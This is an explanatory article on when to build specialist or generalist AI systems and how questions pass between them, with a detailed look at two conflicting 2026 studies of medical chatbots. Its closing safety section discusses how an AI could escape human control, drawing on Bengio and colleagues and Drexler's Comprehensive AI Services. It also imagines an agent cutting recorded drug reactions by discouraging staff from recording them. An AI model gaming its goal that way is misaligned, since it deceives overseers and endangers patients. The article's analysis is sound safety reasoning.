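# Specialist and generalist AI systems: when to build each, and how they can defer to one another

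## Specialists, generalists and the ways a question passes between them

A generalist is an AI system meant to handle questions from any field. The usual examples are the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. A specialist is an AI system built, trained or equipped to do well in one field. The two terms are relative. A medical assistant is a specialist compared with a general chatbot, but a generalist compared with a program that only checks whether two drugs are safe together.

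Anyone who has both a specialist and a generalist system must decide which one answers each question. A system defers when it lets another system's answer replace its own, and abstains when it declines to answer and no other AI system takes over. The hard part is telling when deferring would help on a given question, because a system often sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

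### Four things that go by the name of specialist

People use the word "specialist" for at least four arrangements, and only some of them hold knowledge that the generalist lacks.

One kind of specialist is a system built for a particular computation, rather than a language model. A protein-structure predictor takes a protein's amino acid sequence and computes the shape into which the chain folds. A chess engine searches through many positions and scores them. Neither can hold a conversation, but the predictor has parameters fitted to known protein structures and the engine has a purpose-built search, both of which a language model lacks. A language model can describe protein folding at length and still be unable to do the predictor's computation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) allows for pairing the two, noting that an advanced agent could hand a task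 to a specialist model with no notable agency of its own.

Another kind of specialist is a language model fine-tuned on one field. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its parameters towards the field those examples come from. Whether this adds knowledge the generalist lacks depends on the examples. A hospital's unpublished records of drug reactions would supply facts that are in no general model's training data. Textbook questions already in the generalist's training text may add little beyond the expected form of an answer.

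A general model attached to a curated library is also called a specialist. The system searches the library for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval. The extra knowledge is in the library, and the model itself is unchanged. A generalist given the same library and search would no longer differ from this kind of specialist.

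The last case is a general model told to play a role, such as "you are an experienced clinical pharmacist". This instruction adds no knowledge and can make answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) studied such instructions across six language models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest role description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but got the same question wrong when told to play a mathematician.

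Roles did raise scores for writing, extracting information and science questions on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades free-form replies. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured layout that suited the grading model, rather than to new facts. The models they name are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current ones. Current models should still gain no knowledge from a role instruction, since telling a model that it is a pharmacist does not teach it pharmacology. A role instruction alone therefore does not make a specialist in the sense defined above.

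### Four routes for a question

Suppose a patient asks a general medical assistant whether a new antibiotic is safe with the blood thinner she already takes, and a drug-interaction specialist is available. There are four ways to bring in the specialist.

A router is a component that chooses which system answers a question, usually before any system has tried. It might detect two drug names in the question and send it straight to the specialist. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2,289 studies, describes recent routers that learn this choice from people's preferences between answers or from benchmark results. Routing takes little compute because only one system has to run. But a router normally has only the question to go on, so it can misjudge a hard question that looks easy.

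In a cascade, one system answers first, and a second is called only if that answer looks doubtful. For example, a general assistant might draft a reply, and a check would then decide whether to send it or pass the question to a specialist. The check may be a separate verifying program, a model trained to score answers, or a test of the probabilities that the first model assigned to its own words. A cascade has more evidence than a router because it has an actual answer to examine, but it must generate two answers whenever it escalates. It also needs a calibrated confidence signal, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

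Designers often combine routers with cascades. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a hybrid called cascade routing. A plain cascade runs its models in a fixed order, typically from smallest to largest. Cascade routing picks the best next model at each step, so it can skip or reorder models.

Systems can also discuss a question. The assistant and the specialist both answer the patient's question, each receives the other's answer and may revise its own, and a rule then produces a single reply. This requires at least two answers for every question, including the easy ones, but it shows whether the two systems disagree, which routing does not reveal. Mai and colleagues exclude from their review any method that runs every model and then merges the answers, reasoning that such a method makes no selection and so saves no computation.

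An orchestrator handles a whole job rather than a single question. It is an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, and it splits the job into parts, assigns them and combines the results. Asked to "review this patient's medicines before her operation", an orchestrator might have one system extract the list of drugs from her notes, send the list to the drug-interaction specialist, have a third system look up the surgical guidelines, and then write the summary. If the first system misses a drug, the summary will be wrong even if every later step is done perfectly.

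Researchers report different problems with these routes. Mai and colleagues found that 75% of the work on choosing between models reports poor calibration as a failure, while 46% of the work on teams of agents reports errors spreading from one step to the next. These percentages reflect what researchers write about, so they are a poor guide to how often deployed systems fail. The evidence is also weakest in multi-agent work, where publication is growing fastest. The reviewers rated 48% of the comparisons they appraised there as having a high risk of bias, against 38% overall.

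Much of this literature concerns a different pair of systems from the patient's assistant and its drug specialist. Mai and colleagues present the choice between models chiefly as a way to save money by sending routine queries to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one. If the large model is at least as good on every kind of question, the only reasons to use the small one are cost and speed. But a specialist and a generalist are each better on some questions, so passing a question between them can improve accuracy as well as save money, though it can also reduce accuracy if the question goes to the wrong system.

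### Expert systems and the contract net

The first specialists in AI were expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge written mainly as if–then rules. Work on Dendral, which helped chemists identify organic molecules, began at Stanford University in 1964. MYCIN, which followed there in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics.

MYCIN was also an early example of a specialist that could not detect its competence boundary, the line between questions a system answers reliably and those it does not. McCarthy (1996), in the web version of an essay from the early 1980s, gave the example of a doctor telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before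 that. McCarthy added that the physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. The doctor therefore did the routing, and MYCIN could be useful without detecting its own limits as long as a doctor was using it.

When many programs share a network, each task has to be matched with a suitable program. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called this the connection problem and solved it with something close to a market. A node (a processor holding several specialised procedures) that has a task becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on the ones that suit them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner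 may split the task further and become a manager itself.

Smith's worked example was a simulated network for mapping vehicle traffic. Managers, which were nodes with computing power but no sensors, announced that they needed signal data. Sensor nodes bid to the nearest manager, giving their positions and sensor types, and each manager chose a set of bidders that covered its area. Managers and sensor nodes thus chose each other based on what each node reported about itself. This works well for positions and sensor types, but less well for a language model's estimate of its own chance of being right. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar scheme for present-day agents, with competitive bids and digital certificates of skill.

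### The "experts" inside a mixture of experts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented a way to train a system of many separate networks so that each learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The paper called these networks "experts", a misleading term. Another network, the gating network, takes each input and gives every expert a weight.

The trick was in how they scored errors. Write $d$ for the desired output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for the weight that the gating network gives it. Earlier systems had scored the blend of all the experts:

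$$E = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Under that rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, so many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert separately against the whole target:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

Now an expert that does better than the weighted average on some case gains weight for that case, and one that does worse loses it. The experts compete, and they drift apart into different regions of the problem. (The experiments used a logarithmic variant of this formula, which performed better.)

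The task was to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts got 90% of the test cases right, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with almost no weight. The active ones had learned during training, without being assigned roles, to divide the work between two pairs of easily confused vowels.

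Many modern language models use the same idea on a far larger scale, mainly to save computation. A gate sends each token, a word or piece of a word, to a few experts out of a larger set. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labelled hundreds of these experts automatically and concluded that each typically performs a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. They concluded that the experts are not specialists in broad domains such as medicine or law.

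*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) complicates this a little. The researchers took text from several domains, including medicine, and identified the neurons (the small computing units inside experts) that contributed most in each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Neurons that mattered to only one domain were concentrated in a minority of experts, and the gate sent those experts a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other text. The experts still served several domains, so they lean towards particular fields but are not cleanly divided by field. This fits with what Herbst and colleagues saw, since an expert that closes LaTeX brackets will process more mathematics than medicine even if it doesn't specialise in mathematics.

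When we ask who should answer the patient, a mixture of experts counts as one system. Its experts train together, the gate switches between them from token to token, and each expert produces a list of numbers that the network adds into its running computation. No expert gives an answer that anyone could accept, doubt or pass to someone else. A generalist or a specialist may well be a mixture of experts inside.

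### A running example

Of the patient's two systems, the general medical assistant is the generalist and the drug-interaction system is the specialist. In this example, they receive 1,000 medical questions, of which 300 are about drug interactions and 700 are about other matters. These figures are invented and don't describe a real product.

| Questions | Number | Generalist right | Specialist right |
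|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 300 | 80% (240) | 92% (276) |
| Other medical matters | 700 | 85% (595) | 50% (350) |
| All | 1,000 | 835 | 626 |

Always asking the generalist gives 240 + 595 = 835 right answers, while always asking the specialist gives 276 + 350 = 626. The specialist gets 36 more right in its own field but 245 fewer elsewhere, so a clinic that could use only one system would choose the generalist. Passing questions between the two improves on always asking the generalist only if it gets more than 835 right.

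## Deciding whether a specialist is worth building

The clinic in the example already has its drug-interaction specialist. A clinic without one would have to build or buy it, which makes sense only if the specialist outperforms the best general system by enough to justify its cost. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. Some argue from first principles that a specialist should win in its own field, while others point to general models that have overtaken systems built for one purpose. Two medical studies tested the question directly in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

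### The argument from limited resources

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for building specialists. They want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence, often taken to mean AI that can do everything a human can. They propose aiming instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

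Their performance argument is that every system has limited computing power, memory and training, so one that spreads these over many tasks has less for each. Also, when one network learns several tasks together, a change to its parameters that improves one task may make another worse, an effect called negative transfer. A system that concentrates on one task should therefore do it better than an equally large system that must also cover unrelated ones. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist.

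The main example in favor of specialists is AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor whose designers chose its training and architecture for that single task. It is good evidence for building specialists that do a different computation from a language model, but weaker evidence for building a medical chatbot, which does much the same computation as a general chatbot.

The argument also compares systems with equal resources, which real competitors seldom have. If a general developer spends a thousand times as much as a firm that specializes in medicine, and only 1% of that spending helps with medicine, that 1% is still ten times the specialist's whole budget. Tasks also don't always interfere with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several together can help when they share an underlying structure.

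The experts inside a mixture-of-experts model don't divide the work cleanly by field, so the success of these models gives little reason to train a separate network for medicine. This holds even if their success suggests, as some advocates of specialist systems argue, that broad systems work best by specialising internally.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which look for the best point of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Let $f$ be a function from a finite set $X$ to a finite set $Y$. An algorithm tries $m$ different points of $X$ and sees the value of $f$ at each, which gives a list of values $d_m^y$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

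$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sums run over every possible function from $X$ to $Y$. Averaged over all those functions, both algorithms are equally likely to see any given list of values. No measure of success that depends only on the values can then favour one algorithm over the other. Wolpert had published a related result for prediction a year earlier. Averaged over every way the answers could turn out, all learning methods make the same share of errors on cases outside their training data.

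A pharmacologist predicting whether each of two new drug pairs is safe or unsafe together faces four possible outcomes. Whatever she predicts, she gets both pairs right in one outcome, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If the four outcomes were equally likely, she would average one right out of two, the same as tossing a coin. She does better in practice because they aren't equally likely. Drugs that act on the same enzyme often interact, and she knows which drugs those are.

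The theorem shows that a method needs assumptions that fit the problems it is used on, but those assumptions don't have to be narrow. Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist does no better than a generalist or random guessing. Real tasks are a tiny, orderly subset of those problems, and they share a lot of structure. Reading English, doing arithmetic and knowing what kidneys do all help with choosing a drug dose, and each helps with many other tasks too.

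Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among a finite set of tasks should beat one that divides it among infinitely many, since each task would then get almost nothing. This is a separate argument, because the theorem contains no energy budget, and a useful generalist only has to handle the tasks people bring to it, not infinitely many. They are more convincing when they use the theorem against definitions of general intelligence that require strong performance on every computable problem, which a hospital choosing a medical model doesn't need.

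Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They say that even if brains could in principle run any program, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, who plays far worse than the best chess programs.

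The two sides disagree partly because Hassabis describes what a brain could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn within them. The chess example shows that a specialist can far outperform a very able generalist, but it doesn't settle whether a specialist or a generalist will answer medical questions better. Chess engines do a kind of search that people do badly, whereas medical questions come in language and draw on a literature that general models can also read.

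### Why general models overtake specialist ones

The case for generalists is that skills learned in one field carry over to others, and that the largest developers can afford much more training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that once general models are large and complex enough to take in text, images or data from a specialized field, "they often outperform smaller bespoke models".

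Richard Sutton made a broader claim of this sort in 2019. His "bitter lesson" is that methods that improve as computing power grows tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish knowledge of a field from focus on it. They say that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

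That reply is consistent, but it leaves the specialist developer with a smaller advantage. If expert knowledge of medicine matters less over time, the developer's remaining advantages are its choice of training data, its training objective and the effort it spends on one group of users. A general developer can supply some of that too, by adding medical data to a model that already reads and reasons well. Whether that is enough to match a specialist has to be measured.

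### What a small specialist can save

A specialist that is no more accurate than a generalist may still be worth building if it is cheaper to run. Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argued this in 2025 in *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI*. They observed that software agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a fixed format. A small model tuned on those jobs can often do them, and a large model can handle the rest. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. NVIDIA sells chips that run language models and publishes its own small models, so it has a commercial interest in more companies deploying them.

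The saving has to cover the cost of building the specialist. Suppose that building it costs $F$, and that each question costs $c_G$ with the generalist and $c_S$ with the specialist. The specialist pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_G - c_S}$$

questions. To take invented figures, a specialist that costs $50,000 to build and saves two cents a question needs 2.5 million questions to break even. A hospital department may never ask that many, while a company that processes insurance claims might do so in weeks. The calculation also assumes that the two systems are equally accurate and that nobody has to retrain the specialist in the meantime.

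This argument applies to small models, but specialist products aren't always cheap. The *Peer Review File* (2026) that *Nature Medicine* published with one of the two medical studies lists prices from February 2026. An individual subscription that includes UpToDate Expert AI, a clinical assistant, cost about $699 a year. Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer would cost three cents, so $699 would buy about 23,000 such exchanges, or fewer after charges for search and the model's hidden reasoning. Another clinical assistant, OpenEvidence, was free for verified clinicians in the United States because it carries advertising.

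### The study that general models won

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are language models for doctors that look up medical literature before answering. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared them with general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The team, led from NYU Langone Health, released a first version in December 2025 and published a much revised one in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026.

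The first version used 1,000 items from two public benchmarks. Half came from MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The other half came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, where a grader checks each reply against criteria that physicians helped write. The general models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 scored highest.

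The *Peer Review File* reproduces serious objections from the journal's reviewers. Both benchmarks were public, so the general models might have been trained on the questions and answers. OpenAI had made HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the replies, and an OpenAI model came first. No physician had judged any answers. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but used an API, a connection that lets a program send questions automatically, for the general models. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short.

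The authors then tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and had those three models grade the HealthBench replies by majority vote. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. Three physicians out of a panel of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The average scores on these real questions were:

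| System | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Free summary in Google Search | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 3.17 |

The general models also won on both public benchmarks. Contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training, is an unlikely explanation for their lead on the 100 clinician questions, which had never been public. The study came to treat the physicians' scores as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

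OpenEvidence's weakest score was 2.84, for clarity, and the authors concluded that it had a problem with communication rather than knowledge. In the physicians' notes on low-scoring answers, 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised replies concerned OpenEvidence. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, Google's summary declined 6%, and every other system declined 1–3%. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

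### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and wrote to *Nature Medicine* asking for a retraction and an apology. Its main complaint was contamination, but it also objected to how HealthBench awards points. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's example of a reply that scored 20% lower for leaving out a particular email header. OpenEvidence also said that the researchers added the real questions only after reviewers criticised the study, which Kucharski confirmed from the review record. But the reviewers had asked for better evidence, and adding it was the right response.

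Kucharski also recalls that the summer before, OpenEvidence had announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, which MedQA imitates. The company had used a very similar test as evidence of quality when the result suited it, though contamination is still a fair objection to MedQA.

The conflict-of-interest charge is harder to assess. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence claimed that the authors had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had made the disclosures that the journal and institution required. The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but that date alone doesn't show whether the request came earlier. If the charge is true, it would be a reason to look for bias in the choice of questions and the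 grading, but it wouldn't show that the scores are wrong.

### The study that the specialist won

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached a second group of researchers about another comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). The group released a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

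The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. For questions in their own specialty, 149 physicians compared two answers side by side without knowing which system wrote which. They judged which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The main measure was the win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, and ranges from −100 to 100 points.

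| Quality judged | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |

A win difference of 24.7 for accuracy means that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer more often than the other one, counting even slight preferences, not that OpenEvidence got 24.7% more questions right. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons, lost 14.7% and tied about 40%. Counting only answers that a physician called "much better" reduces its overall lead for accuracy to 9.6 points.

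OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. The authors have no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check their work.

The choice of physicians is another weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 of them, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the graders already had accounts with the company. Those with accounts gave it a win difference of 33.8 for accuracy, while those without gave it 22.6, so familiarity may explain only part of its lead. This comparison can't show whether the physicians who replied resemble those who didn't.

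### What could explain the reversal

The two groups made different choices at nearly every step of testing real questions:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Users of a private GPT at NYU Langone | Users of OpenEvidence |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand through its website, February 2026 | Through its API, June 2026 |
| Graders | 12 physicians with no known matching to topics | 149 physicians matched by specialty |
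| Task | Score each answer separately | Compare two answers |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from people who already used the kind of system that won. People learn what a tool does well and ask it those questions, so either set could favour the kind of system its askers were using. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and those in the other study were far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are all a sentence or less, so length may matter less than Oermann suggests.

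The choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies found different winners. Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the benchmarks that general models had won in the NYU study, and OpenEvidence still came first, though with a smaller win difference of 14.1 for accuracy. The studies also used different graders, and the NYU team had collected some of the clinical tools' benchmark answers in autumn 2025, months before it tested the newest general models.

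The use of AI graders doesn't fully explain the reversal either. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, though they ranked the other systems quite differently from the physicians, and GPT-5.5 notably favoured its own answers. On the NYU clinicians' questions, physicians themselves preferred the general models.

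A more promising explanation is how the answers were presented. The NYU team kept each system's original format because, they reasoned, clinicians have to read it that way, and OpenEvidence did worst on clarity. Feng and colleagues used the API, partly to avoid errors from copying text off the website, and displayed all answers in the same format, which could have removed some of OpenEvidence's disadvantage. The website's formatting should matter to a hospital that plans to use the website, but it might not matter to one that plans to build OpenEvidence into its own software.

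Answer length affected the ratings too. In the second study, every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably lowered its ratings. OpenEvidence won even when its answers were shorter, so length alone doesn't explain its lead.

The physicians also often disagreed with each other about individual answers. In the NYU study, they agreed on exact scores only slightly more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10–0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement), although their scores were usually within one point of each other. Agreement in the second study was also modest. Averages over many ratings can still be reliable, but small changes to the instructions could change which answer a physician prefers.

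To separate these causes, researchers would have to collect new answers from every system at the same time, on both sets of questions, and grade them by both methods. The second group's questions are available, but the NYU team has published only its scoring guide and sample questions, so outsiders can't run the whole test.

Neither study isolates the value of specialisation. In both, the general models had web search, but not the medical library and search system that OpenEvidence uses. The second study shows that physicians who use OpenEvidence have good reason to keep using it for the kinds of questions they already ask it, but not whether a general model with the same library would do as well.

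A third set of results favours the clinical tools. The ARISE research network built NOHARM, a benchmark that uses real requests for specialist advice to measure potentially harmful recommendations. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for general models. Most of the severe errors were missing recommendations. The results come from a preprint. They cover only clinical companies that agreed to provide API access, so they may leave out weaker products. They suggest that a system can score higher on general quality and still omit something important more often.

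None of these comparisons measures whether patients recover sooner or suffer fewer mistakes. Ghassemi told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of the systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician, uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as a drug dose and a general model for tricky cases.

### Fine-tuned specialists in other tests

Outside these medical products, results depend heavily on the task. One example is relation extraction, which means finding statements in text that link two things, such as a drug and the enzyme it blocks. Small models tuned for this task scored 0.88 on one benchmark, while untuned frontier models scored 0.70. One small model tuned on a mixture of fields did nearly as well as models tuned on a single field, so training on the task seems to have mattered more than restricting the model to one subject. These results don't show how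 a frontier model would do after the same tuning.

Other results favour general models. A version of Meta's Llama model tuned on medicine did worse than its general counterpart on jargon, and general models have outperformed models built for counselling. Further training can damage skills a model already had and make it overconfident. Relation extraction has a fixed form of answer that a model can practise, whereas counselling calls on a wider range of skills, which a narrow set of training examples may not cover.

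The generalist that a specialist has to beat also depends on the field. On XpertBench, which tests models on expert work in several fields, no model leads in all of them. A developer who compares a legal specialist with the general model that leads in medicine might therefore choose too weak a baseline.

### How to run the comparison

A useful test starts with the questions the system will face. The clinic should collect them before choosing a product, preferably from people who don't already use one of the candidates. Questions that doctors have asked colleagues or a hospital pharmacist would work. The questions should be private, so that no developer could have trained on them. If the clinic wants a specialist only for drug interactions, the test should concentrate on those. A specialist's poor performance in other fields matters only if it will receive questions about them.

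The clinic should then compare the specialist, the best current generalist for that field, and the same generalist with the specialist's documents and tools. Neither medical study included the third system. If it matches the specialist, the clinic can spend its money on the library rather than on changing the model. If the specialist still does better, its training or design is adding something. Each system also needs carefully written instructions, since a developer can make its own product look good by comparing it with a badly prompted rival.

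Graders should know the field but not which system wrote each answer. Showing all answers in one format makes the source harder to guess and the comparison of content fairer. If the clinic will use a product through the product's own website, it should judge that layout separately. Graders should also record whether each answer is right before saying which they prefer, because the more pleasant answer may contain a mistake.

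AI models can do some of the grading once someone has checked them against physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested models as graders on five clinical tasks. The best proprietary model matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on some tasks, but no single base model did so on all five. The paper also checked four of the tasks for a systematic tendency of models to favour their own answers and found none, although Feng and colleagues did see one in GPT-5.5. A clinic therefore can't assume that a grader that worked in one test will be fair in another.

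The test also has to include enough questions to measure the gap between the two systems reliably. In the invented example, the specialist gets 92% of drug-interaction questions right and the generalist 80%. With 100 questions, the measured gap of about 12 points would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points either way, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. With 300 questions, the margin would fall to about 5.5 points. Telling apart two systems that differ by only two or three points would take thousands of questions.

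Finally, the clinic should keep the questions private and repeat the test when either system changes. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the OpenAI model in these medical comparisons went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.5. In their replies in the *Peer Review File*, the NYU researchers called their results a snapshot and accepted that tuning for a field and curated libraries may become more valuable if general models improve more slowly. If general models keep improving, a specialist that was worth buying may not be worth renewing a year later.

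## Judging whether narrow systems are safer

A clinic might want a specialist system for drug interactions, even if it is no more accurate than a general model, because the clinic believes a system built for one job can do less damage than one built for any job. Whether this is true depends on what is narrow about the system, and people who make the claim mean at least three different things by it.

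### Three meanings of "narrow"

A system has narrow ability if it can do only one kind of task well. A drug-interaction checker that can't write software won't break into the hospital's computers, even if someone asks it to.

A system has narrow permissions if it can take only a few actions. A checker that can only read two drug names and display a warning can't change a prescription, even if the model inside it can explain how prescriptions work.

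A system has narrow goals if it tries only to complete its current task. The checker, for example, answers and then stops. An agent told to reduce the hospital's drug reactions over the coming year has a much broader goal, which it might pursue by improving prescriptions or by discouraging staff from recording reactions.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others. A general language model behind a web form with two boxes has broad ability but narrow permissions. A share-trading program may use only price data and still have permission to spend millions.

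In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency in nearly the same way. Their three "pillars" are intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of that risk. The claim doesn't cover deliberate misuse or wrong answers.

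### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of the most detailed arguments for building many bounded systems instead of one general agent. He called this approach Comprehensive AI Services. Many writers on AI risk at the time imagined a single agent with its own goals that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

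He argues that software can take over the tasks of AI research and development one at a time. These tasks include designing algorithms, training models and testing them. As software takes them over, research speeds up and produces better software for doing research. This improvement happens across the whole research process, so no system has to rewrite itself.

Drexler next considers what people want from AI, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. He treats each of these as a service, which typically delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. No single service needs every skill. When people want something that no existing service provides, they need a way to develop a new one, and that development can itself be a service.

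A collection that includes this development service could eventually do anything a general agent could. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides from January 2019, Drexler wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. If he is right, nobody has to build one agent that has all the skills and holds long-term goals.

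Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A very good translator would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, so its ability could be extremely broad. But its task begins with one text and ends with another. Training it for quality and efficiency rewards it for using its computation to translate. Any computation it used to acquire resources or avoid shutdown would make it a worse translator. His case therefore depends on narrow goals, and to some extent on narrow permissions, but not on narrow ability.

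Developers also have more ways to control separate services than a single agent that does everything internally. They can choose what information each component receives, reset its memory to a saved state, or compress it into a smaller model. They can also have independent systems criticise one another's proposals.

Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Criminals could use the services, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. He thought someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He also worried that interacting services might together amount to an agent nobody designed, and he left the conditions for avoiding this to further study.

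Contrary to Drexler's picture, developers now usually build a general model first and adapt it to many services, so each service may have abilities it never needs. Drexler allowed for broad knowledge, so this doesn't refute him. But it means that developers can't rely much on a service lacking a skill, and safety depends more on what the service is allowed to do and what it is trying to achieve.

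### Will people choose tools over agents?

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had already raised the serious objection that users will prefer agents to tools because agents are faster and cheaper. Here, a tool gives a person information or advice and the person decides what to do, whereas an agent acts by itself. For example, a firm whose software trades on its own will beat a firm whose staff confirm every trade.

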